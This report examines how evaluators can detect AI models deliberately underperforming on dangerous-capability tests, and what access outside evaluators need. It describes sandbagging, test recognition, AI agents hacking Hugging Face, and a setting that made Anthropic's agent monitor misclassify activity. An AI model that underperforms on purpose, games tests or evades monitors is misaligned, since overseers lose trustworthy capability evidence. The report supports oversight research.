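A model that does badly on purpose can mislead a reviewer even when the records are complete and the staff are honest. Suppose Heron solves 12 of 100 hacking tasks. It may be bad at hacking. If it isn't, the developer may have run an honest but weak test, or Heron may have been sandbagging (holding back on purpose). The developer may also have arranged the low score by testing a different or weakened version or by leaving out successful runs.

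| Explanation | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Honest but weak test | The score rises with ordinary improvements, such as a debugger or more attempts; transcripts show Heron trying and getting stuck |
| Heron holds back | The score stays low with good tools but jumps after brief training on worked examples; Heron's reasoning mentions failing on purpose |
| Developer arranges the score | The tested version differs from the released one; runs are missing; staff contradict the report |

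These signs overlap, since brief training can also raise the score of a model that was only unfamiliar with the test's format. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) adds a case that fits none of the rows neatly, in which a developer tries to remove a dangerous ability but the model only stops showing it. The developer may then honestly report a low score for a model that still has the ability.

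A regulator who only has to decide on safeguards can often ignore why a model first scored low. If better testing raises Heron's score from 12% to 55% and the threshold is 50%, Heron needs the safeguards whatever the reason for the first score. But the reason affects which other results the regulator should doubt. If the model lacked a debugger, the regulator need only doubt that test. If the model held back, it may have done so in other tests too, and if the developer rigged the result, the regulator should no longer take its word for the others.

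### An exercise with planted sandbaggers

*Propensities Please* (2026), a study of models that hide their tendencies, notes that sandbagging is hard to detect because testers may not know a model's real ability. To avoid this problem, researchers train models to do badly unless the prompt contains a password. Entering the password shows the model's real ability, so the researchers can check whether a detection method was right.

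Taylor and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, used such models in a contest between two teams. The first team prepared five models. Two underperformed on at least one test, and the other three were honest, though two of those had odd habits, such as switching languages while reasoning. The second team, of three or four people, had to find the sandbaggers. To win, it had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagger was sandbagging, and no more than 50% confident that any honest model was.

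In the first round, the second team had 160 person-hours to question the models, read transcripts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly, whereas tossing a coin would average 2.5. It considered all three honest models more than 90% likely to be sandbagging, and the only model it judged fit to deploy was a sandbagger. In the second round, it had another 80 hours and could train the models, and it classified two of five correctly.

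One of the honest models was small and weak, but the first team had made it look larger. The second team expected more from it and put the chance that it was sandbagging at 95%. Testers who suspect sandbagging can evidently mistake a real lack of ability for it.

With so few models, the study can't give a reliable detection rate for each method, but Taylor and colleagues describe how each one performed, including some they tried only afterwards:

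| Method | Access needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Outputs | Caught one of two sandbaggers in an easier trial round; misled the team in the final |
| Trying other prompts | Ability to query the model | An 8-point gain pointed to one sandbagger, but many prompts helped honest models as much |
| Probes for deception | Internal activity | Correctly pointed to one sandbagger; the odd habits caused false alarms |
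| Adding random noise to the weights | Weights | Best scores rose by about 9% on average where models held back and 4% where they didn't |
| Training not to refuse | Fine-tuning | No gain |
| Training on one correct solution | Fine-tuning | Recovered the full ability of both sandbaggers; some honest models gained 10 points or more |

In this study, training a model not to refuse stopped the refusals but did not recover the hidden ability. Earlier studies found that such training could help, but their training material was closer to the tests. If the worry is sandbagging, a low score from a low-refusal version of Heron is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that Heron lacks the ability.

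The first team trained its models directly to underperform, so the exercise resembles deception by a dishonest developer more than a model deciding for itself to fail. A model that has to think about whether to fail might reveal its decision in its reasoning, or it might resist attempts to draw out its ability. Taylor and colleagues accept that the results could err in either direction.

### What answers and reasoning can reveal

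A tester who can't train a model can look for scores well below what guessing would produce. On a test with four options per question, someone who guesses every answer gets about 25% right. A much lower score suggests that the test-taker recognised the right answers and avoided them. On 100 such questions, a guesser would get ten or fewer right only about once in 7,000 tests. Psychologists use this method to detect patients who exaggerate memory problems.

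Checking for scores below chance worked badly on small language models in *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026). When told to underperform, the models favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. A score at chance therefore doesn't rule out deliberate underperformance, though a score well below chance is strong evidence of withheld knowledge. The method is also useless for Heron's exploit-writing tasks, where guessing would score close to zero and no score could fall well below that.

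Testers can also look for signs of deliberate underperformance in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. A statement such as "I should get this wrong" is strong evidence, but the absence of one is much less informative. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) cites an earlier study in which frontier models underperformed without alerting monitors of their reasoning 16–36% of the time.

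Probes look for patterns in a model's internal activity and don't depend on what it writes. But a probe that works on one model may fail on another, and *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites evidence that probes generalise poorly across types of deception. An auditor would have to show that a probe works on Heron before treating a negative result as reassuring.

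### Whether further training recovers a hidden ability

Training has worked best so far at bringing out abilities that models withhold. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that training on a few good worked examples often restored the locked ability, even when the examples came from a narrower subject. Reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens the successful ones, also often worked but was less reliable.

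Taylor and colleagues needed only one worked example. One example is too little to teach a model a whole skill, so a large gain in score suggests that the model already had the skill. But the gain doesn't measure how much the model had withheld. In a check after the contest, one example raised a sandbagger's score on hacking puzzles by about 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13.

The example also has to come from the same kind of task as the test. One of the two sandbaggers held back only on hacking puzzles, and training it on other tasks did not change how it did on those puzzles. Heron's testers would therefore need a worked exploit, which an expert could write. For open-ended research, there may be no agreed correct solution to train on.

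A higher score after brief training is poor proof that a model had been underperforming deliberately. Suppose 5 of 100 models deliberately underperform, and brief training raises the scores of all 5 but also of 19 of the other 95. Only 5 of the 24 models that improved, or about 21%, would have been underperforming deliberately. The higher scores would still show that all 24 could do better than their first scores suggested.

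More recent work shows that recovering a hidden ability depends on the training method. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to underperform when there were signs of a safety test, then tried to recover the ability. One model passed about 65% of the checks in a coding test normally and about 20% when such a sign was present. Reinforcement learning didn't restore its performance, because it needs successful attempts to build on. Training on worked solutions restored it fully within about 100 steps. On a set of biology questions, ten steps raised another model's score from 80% to 98%.

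This is relevant to OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss, which used reinforcement learning and was the template for Jang and colleagues' biology experiment. It doesn't suggest that gpt-oss deliberately underperformed, since the models that resisted had been trained to do so. But if reinforcement learning fails to raise a score, a reviewer should ask whether the developer also tried worked examples.

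In this study, automated monitors could distinguish the underperforming models from honest, weaker ones, even when given only final outputs. Jang and colleagues call this encouraging but expected, because their models reasoned openly about underperforming. The result doesn't conflict with that of Taylor's team, which had faced models built to defeat such monitoring.

Another approach changes a model's internal activity while it runs and leaves its weights alone. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, compare a model's activity when it answers honestly and when it holds back. The average difference gives a direction, *v*, that separates the two states. At selected layers of the model, they then replace the activity *h* with

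h − (h·v)v + t·v,

where *v* has length one and *t* is the value found along that direction when the model is honest. The formula removes the model's current value along *v* and writes in the honest one. On multiple-choice questions, this recovered 94–101% of the hidden gap in eleven models, about as much as fine-tuning did.

Testers need two to five pairs of examples of the model behaving both ways to find the direction. Heron's testers may never have seen an honest attempt, or may not know which attempts were honest. The direction also depends on how the underperformance arose, so one found in a model trained to hold back didn't work on a model that was only told to. Le and colleagues recovered only 44% of the gap in one model that other researchers had built, and the method failed against one form of suppression. The largest model they tested had 32 billion parameters, so we don't yet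 know whether the method works on frontier models.

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers hid an ability they already knew about, so they could tell when a method had recovered all of it. Heron's testers don't know its true ability. If training leaves its score at 12%, they can reasonably be more confident that Heron is weak, but they can't quantify how much more.

### When a model recognises the test

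Sandbagging has also turned up in a commercial developer's model without anyone planting it for an experiment. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a list of its findings, includes evidence from September 2025 that a pre-release version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 underperformed strategically. The same version showed strong evaluation awareness, meaning it recognised when someone was testing it.

Apollo's test of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 appeared to go better. Apollo told the model that high scores might lead its developer to remove the ability or block the model's release, giving it a reason to do badly. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 still answered every question correctly in two of the tests, with or without this incentive. In a third test, where it had a reason to score below 50%, it scored 99.6%. It was the first OpenAI model Apollo had tested that didn't sandbag on any tasks of this kind.

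Apollo also read the model's reasoning. In the third test, when GPT-5.5 had an incentive to fail, 52% of samples showed moderate or stronger signs that it was treating the task as a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as intended. In some samples, it called the task a "sandbagging/deception eval". Without the incentive, the figure was 0%, so the incentive probably prompted these signs.

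Apollo's scores can't settle whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag on an ordinary hacking test. The model may have answered correctly in Apollo's test because it had no tendency to sandbag, or because it realised that the test rewarded honest answers. It might behave differently on an ordinary hacking test, which contains no such obvious bait.

The samples without clear signs of suspicion offer some reassurance. They make up 48% of the total, and 0.4% of all answers were wrong. If both figures cover the same samples, at most about 0.8% of the answers in this group were wrong, so GPT-5.5 was right more than 99% of the time even when it voiced little or no suspicion. But it may sometimes have recognised the test without writing this down. OpenAI is similarly cautious, concluding that there was little behavioural evidence of sandbagging but also reason not to read too much into the result.

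It is hard to tell whether models are becoming more aware that they are being tested. According to Forkast, a trade news site, Apollo found signs of this awareness in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. But OpenAI reports 22.1% for GPT-5.5 across Apollo's tests, so the figures probably come from different versions, tests or measures. Even a real fall could mean either that a model recognises fewer tests or that it mentions them less often.

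A model's awareness that it is being tested can also leave its developer without an outside assessment. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, and Ivanov, a forum writer who quotes Anthropic's system card, says one reason was the model's strong evaluation awareness. Declining was more useful than reporting a clean result Apollo didn't trust, but the model was released without Apollo's view on whether it would deceive its testers.

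More realistic tests help with part of the problem. AISI built a scaffold in which models mostly couldn't tell whether ordinary coding tasks were tests or real use. When prompted to judge, they could still reliably identify alignment tests, because the tasks themselves were a clue. Models may also recognize many tests of dangerous ability, since ordinary users rarely ask for one working exploit after another.

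The EU's code of practice already requires developers to use elicitation methods that minimise the risk of a model deceiving its testers, including by sandbagging (Apollo Research, 2026). For now, a verifier could check that a developer trained the model on worked examples and looked for signs of awareness, but not that these steps had removed the risk.

### Catching a developer that arranges a low score

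A developer that cheats leaves evidence outside the model, so the checks on it differ from those on a sandbagging model.

| Check | What it could expose | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Attested model identity | A substituted model | Prototypes work, but only on small models or short requests |
| Comparison with the released model | A substituted or weakened version | Outsiders have found differences between versions, but not a proven case of cheating |
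| Matching test logs to computing records | Omitted runs | Proposed |
| Staff interviews | All three | Proposed as part of audits; no measured success rate |
| Whistleblower protection | All three | Law in California; no publicly known case involving a rigged capability test |

Attestation can tie a score to a particular set of weights, but it can't show that those weights were the strongest version the developer had. A verifier also needs to know that the same weights, or a close variant, were released to the public.

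Outsiders can check for deliberate underperformance by repeating some of the tests after release. The public version refuses dangerous requests, so they should either use harmless tasks or obtain a low-refusal copy of the released model. If the version given to testers solved 40% of ordinary programming tasks and the released one solves 55%, the developer has to explain the difference. There may be a good reason, such as further training between the two versions or, as may have happened with Epoch's test of o3, a different computing budget.

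A developer can also supply a misconfigured version by accident. After AISI found a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI updated them, but a configuration problem in the version it supplied prevented AISI from checking the final safeguards. An attested record would have helped to identify what AISI had received, but someone would still have had to notice that the configuration was wrong.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends staff interviews, which could uncover omitted runs that left no obvious trace in the records. An auditor could separately ask each engineer who tested Heron for the highest score they had seen and which version produced it. If one remembers 45% and the report says 12%, the auditor knows which logs to request. METR's written questions to OpenAI were a step in this direction, but OpenAI answered as a company, so METR could not compare individual accounts.

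Whistleblower protection helps more when someone has rigged a score than when a test is merely weak, since a weak test may break no rule. If a manager replaced Heron with a weaker model or deleted the best run, the published result may well be materially false under California's law, and an engineer who knew would have much firmer grounds for reporting it than for reporting a weak test. But if Heron itself deliberately underperformed, she may not know that there is anything to report.

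## Whether outsiders have the access, time and independence they need

To find out whether Heron is performing below its ability, testers would have to train it on worked exploits, which only the developer can allow. The developer also controls the low-refusal version, the internal scores and the testing deadline. Because most outside testing is voluntary for developers, a developer can set terms under which even a skilled team would miss the same ability the developer missed.

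### Three levels of access

The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without specifying what that means in practice. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels to fill this gap. Each level includes everything in the one before. These are the parts that matter most for elicitation:

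| | Access Level 1 | Added at Level 2 | Added at Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries before release; a version that doesn't refuse; reasoning traces; filters switched off | Fine-tuning on the testers' own data; control of sampling; token probabilities | Full view of internal activity; fine-tuning with a custom objective |
| Developer's own tests | Statements about results and elicitation techniques | Detailed description of methods | Full reports and transcripts |
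| Set-up | System prompt; tools and permissions | Settings used to run the model | How the scaffold works |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

At Level 1, testers can tell a refusal from a failure and read the model's reasoning to see where it got stuck. Charnock and colleagues still expect them to find only obvious problems. Level 2 adds fine-tuning, which has the best record so far of recovering abilities that a model withholds.

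Token probabilities save testers time. Suppose Heron gives the right answer to a multiple-choice question 2% of the time. Ten samples would probably not include it, but the probabilities would show the 2% immediately. Probabilities help less with exploits, which a model can write in countless ways, so testers would still have to run many attempts.

The levels roughly follow what companies already provide and how much a leak could harm them, but a check on elicitation needs access in a different order. An evaluator at Level 2 could fine-tune Heron but would have to trust the developer's description of its own tests. The evaluator would get transcripts and details of how the scaffold works only at Level 3, although the scaffold made the clearest difference in published comparisons. Charnock and colleagues point out that some transcripts contain hazardous details. But a transcript of Heron failing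 without a debugger would reveal much less than a full view of its internal activity, and a regulator could reasonably ask for such transcripts at every level.

### What evaluators get now

The EU code suggests at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Up to January 2026, Charnock and colleagues found no company that had given outsiders more than 20 business days, and no outside evaluation that had full access to a closed model's internals. They relied on public information, so they may have missed private arrangements.

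More recent cases are mixed. METR had much of the Level 1 model access for GPT-5.6 Sol. But METR had only 10 business days with Claude Opus 5.5, and SecureBio had only a week with GPT-5.5, both well short of 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, build scaffolds or rerun tests that failed. Evaluators may also have no time to read any extra documents the developer sends them.

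Developers worry about theft, with some reason. A tester can use token probabilities to work out details of a model's design. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. It says attackers stole a key to public models in one of them, but it believes they got no sensitive information. For unreleased models, METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes animal codenames and a rule that only staff working on an evaluation can see the model's output.

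Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer Level 2 today, since testers can work through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Their argument is convincing for fine-tuning, because some companies already let paying customers fine-tune their models that way.

### Trading access for data and computing power

The three levels don't specify how much computing power testers should get. Goyal and colleagues tested whether extra data or computing power can make up for limited access. They simulated three audits in which a small neural network, called a probe, acted as the auditor. They varied the probe's size, the number of examples it received, and how much of the audited model it had access to. At the lowest level of access, it received only the model's answers. Higher levels added first the numerical scores behind those answers, then the hidden layers, which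 are the intermediate steps of the model's calculation.

In the first audit, the probe had to estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people:

Δ = | average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0 |

The researchers trained 1,650 small models with different gaps and gave the probe 4 to 100 queries per estimate. With a fairly large probe, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Access to the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between averages of the model's answers, which the probe already had access to.

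The second audit simulated a cheating developer. When the auditor sent a query, the developer sometimes returned the model's response to a different input, chosen to change the answer while looking plausible. Goyal and colleagues measured how often the probe rated a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With answers alone, the probe stayed at about 0.5 regardless of the number of queries. Access to the score behind each answer added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05. Queries beyond about 100 per model added little.

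The third audit tested whether a probe could tell when a language model was lying. It used four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters and the same 0.5-to-1 scale:

| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Seeing one hidden layer was therefore worth slightly more than 30 times as many transcripts. Further layers added 0.01 or less each, and a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts. For Mistral, but not for the other three models, extra transcripts could make up for the missing hidden layers.

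These results carried over badly to new kinds of lies. With the most data and full access, probes scored an average of 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on, but 0.67 on others. In one of the new kinds, a model under pressure chose a different answer from the one it gave in neutral conditions, which is close to sandbagging. On this kind, the probes for Llama and Mistral did about as well as guessing, and more access made them worse.

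None of the three audits measured elicitation. The probe assessed answers that a model had already given and did not elicit better performance. "Compute" meant the size of the probe, while in elicitation it would mostly mean the number of tokens the tested model may use. The second audit is the most relevant to outside testing, because it suggests that a developer who returns false responses through its own interface could escape detection no matter how many questions testers ask. But its models were tiny, with only five inputs each, so this is weak evidence about frontier models.

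The same method could be applied to elicitation. Researchers could take a model with a known hidden ability, vary the testers' tokens, tools and fine-tuning access, and measure how much of the ability they recover. On Heron's invented curve, the score rises by 12 points with each tenfold increase in tokens. If the developer's private scaffold adds 6 points, it is worth

10^(6/12) ≈ 3.2

times the tokens, and testers who can't have the scaffold could ask for a budget 3.2 times as large. If fine-tuning would reveal another 36 points, they would need 1,000 times the tokens, even if the curve stayed straight that far. No developer is likely to agree to that, so the testers would have to insist on fine-tuning.

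### Six days at OpenAI

The inquiry into the Hugging Face breach shows what terms a leading developer offered after a serious incident, though it wasn't a capability test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes those terms in detail. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research conducted the inquiry. They were originally supposed to have two days at OpenAI's offices.

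The seven agreed questions included which models took part, what instructions they had and whether they tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the hacking test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. The investigators could not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or how good OpenAI's safeguards and its own inquiry were. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period under review as July 7 to 13. METR says OpenAI set it at June 26 to July 13, but nearly all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later.

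OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators noted the limits of this material in their draft reports, and OpenAI invited them back twice. On the third visit, it provided a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. If the inquiry had ended after two days, it would have relied on less than a quarter of those transcripts. OpenAI deserves credit for extending the inquiry, but the investigators had no right to an extension.

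They also checked whether the records were complete. They picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board, looked for the action that had written each one, and estimated that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. An auditor could check Heron's logs the same way, by picking 100 jobs at random from the computing records and asking for the matching transcripts. Even if every job had a transcript, about 3% of all jobs could still be missing from the logs, enough to hide a run with a working exploit.

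The investigators could not query the internal model that had led the attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. Locking the model may have been a sensible precaution after a breach, but it would prevent outsiders who are checking elicitation from retesting the model with better tools.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They once missed a large amount of data and sometimes described malicious behaviour too charitably. METR found no case of the agents lying but wasn't confident it would have noticed. Heron's 1,000 attempts at 5 million tokens each would also be far too much for three people to read. Reviewers could at least use another company's model and read a random sample of transcripts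 themselves.

### Who decides what gets published

OpenAI could redact anything non-public except a high-level description of the inquiry's scope and terms. The private version of the report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 to protect its intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased others. They state at the start of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

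OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators made corrections and changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. METR discloses in a footnote that its work depends on good relations with companies, and that it knew a report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. These considerations affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but METR stands by its substantive claims and conclusions.

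OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls the outside report independent. The investigators formed their own view of the evidence, but they didn't have full control over how to present it. Their statement about redactions tells readers whether important facts are missing, but not whether the investigators softened a judgement. In a review of elicitation, that judgement may be the main finding. From the same facts, a reviewer could write that Heron's testing was "reasonable given the time available" or that it "left out an obvious tool". Evaluators could guard against softening by giving their verdict to a regulator before the developer sees the draft. If the published wording changed, the regulator could ask why.

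The dispute over publication goes beyond this case. Goyal and colleagues cite an October 2026 Reuters report whose headline describes "a fight over what gets made public" behind the industry's calls for independent reviews.

### Money without permission

Unlike most auditors, METR takes no fees from the companies it evaluates, but it accepts free access and tokens. The Hugging Face inquiry used about $400,000 in free credits. METR could probably have paid for these itself, since it reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. A small non-profit or university group could not have paid that much.

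Money would not have solved the other problems. OpenAI's filters at first interfered with the investigators' work, and only OpenAI could switch them off. OpenAI also raised the investigators' rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens per minute. An evaluator that refuses fees can still lose its access if it annoys a developer, and METR does most of its evaluations in partnership with one. A common fund would help evaluators who can't afford tokens, but a developer could still refuse them access unless the law gave them a right to it.

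Regulators may also struggle to find experts with no ties to the companies. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners and also gives technical help to the European AI Office. If the European Commission wanted outside experts to check a developer's capability tests, some of the most experienced candidates would already have worked with that developer. This needn't disqualify them, but the Commission should publish the connection.

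### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded assessor works inside a developer, with access close to that of its staff. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, changing a single setting could make the software misclassify an agent's activity, making Anthropic much less likely to monitor it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so an outsider who saw only the model would probably never have found it.

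In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators as a way to verify that developers follow their stated safety practices. Sam Altman then promised independent evaluators employee-like access at OpenAI. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. Anthropic also announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on embedded evaluation.

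The value of these promises will depend on the contracts. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* lists seven questions for developers and evaluators to settle. The last column of the table contains suggested answers for a check on Heron's tests.

| Question | Options in the paper | For Heron |
|---|---|---|
| What may evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; agents' permissions; model alignment | Capability tests as well |
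| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff and documents | All three, including abandoned runs |
| How long do they stay? | Fixed, flexible or continuous | From planning the test until release |
| When do they come? | At the developer's choice, periodically, after an event, or unannounced | Before any claim that Heron is below a threshold |
| What terms apply? | Access, security, independence and legal protection | A right to run Heron with their own tools |
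| What do they publish? | Anything from nothing to a detailed report | Both teams' scores and any disagreement |
| Who hears of serious concerns? | Nobody outside the team, a senior employee, the board or a government body | The regulator, if the developer won't correct its claim |

The paper recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and the same access for outsiders as for employees who do similar work. A developer that refuses a request should explain why. It could redact sensitive information but not findings that merely make it look bad. These terms would have prevented several of the problems in the Hugging Face inquiry, where the investigators got their data in stages and were limited to a short list of questions.

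However, the paper concentrates on the risks of AI that developers use internally. It leaves out evaluations before release because they typically need only remote access to the final model. Remote access may be enough to run a test, but it isn't enough to judge how hard the developer tried, because an outsider can't see abandoned runs or watch how engineers use Heron in their daily work. METR's current proposals for working with developers also focus on other subjects: alignment, control of internal agents and the speed-up of AI research. Embedded assessors may therefore learn a lot about a developer's agents without asking how the developer tested Heron for hacking ability, unless their contract requires it.

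The most worrying option in the paper is an exit clause that lets a developer withdraw before the assessors publish. The paper mentions it as a way to manage legal and reputational risk, which is a real concern, since an American court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. But with such a clause, a developer could invite assessors in, see them get Heron from 44% to 56%, and end the arrangement before anyone outside heard about it. A contract with an exit clause should at least let the assessors announce that the developer used it.

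There may also be too few people for this work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* says evaluators may have to move staff away from pre-release testing. Ten assessors at each of five developers would take 50 of the few hundred people who evaluate frontier AI full time. If those 50 examined only internal agents, fewer people would be left to try to beat the developers' capability scores.
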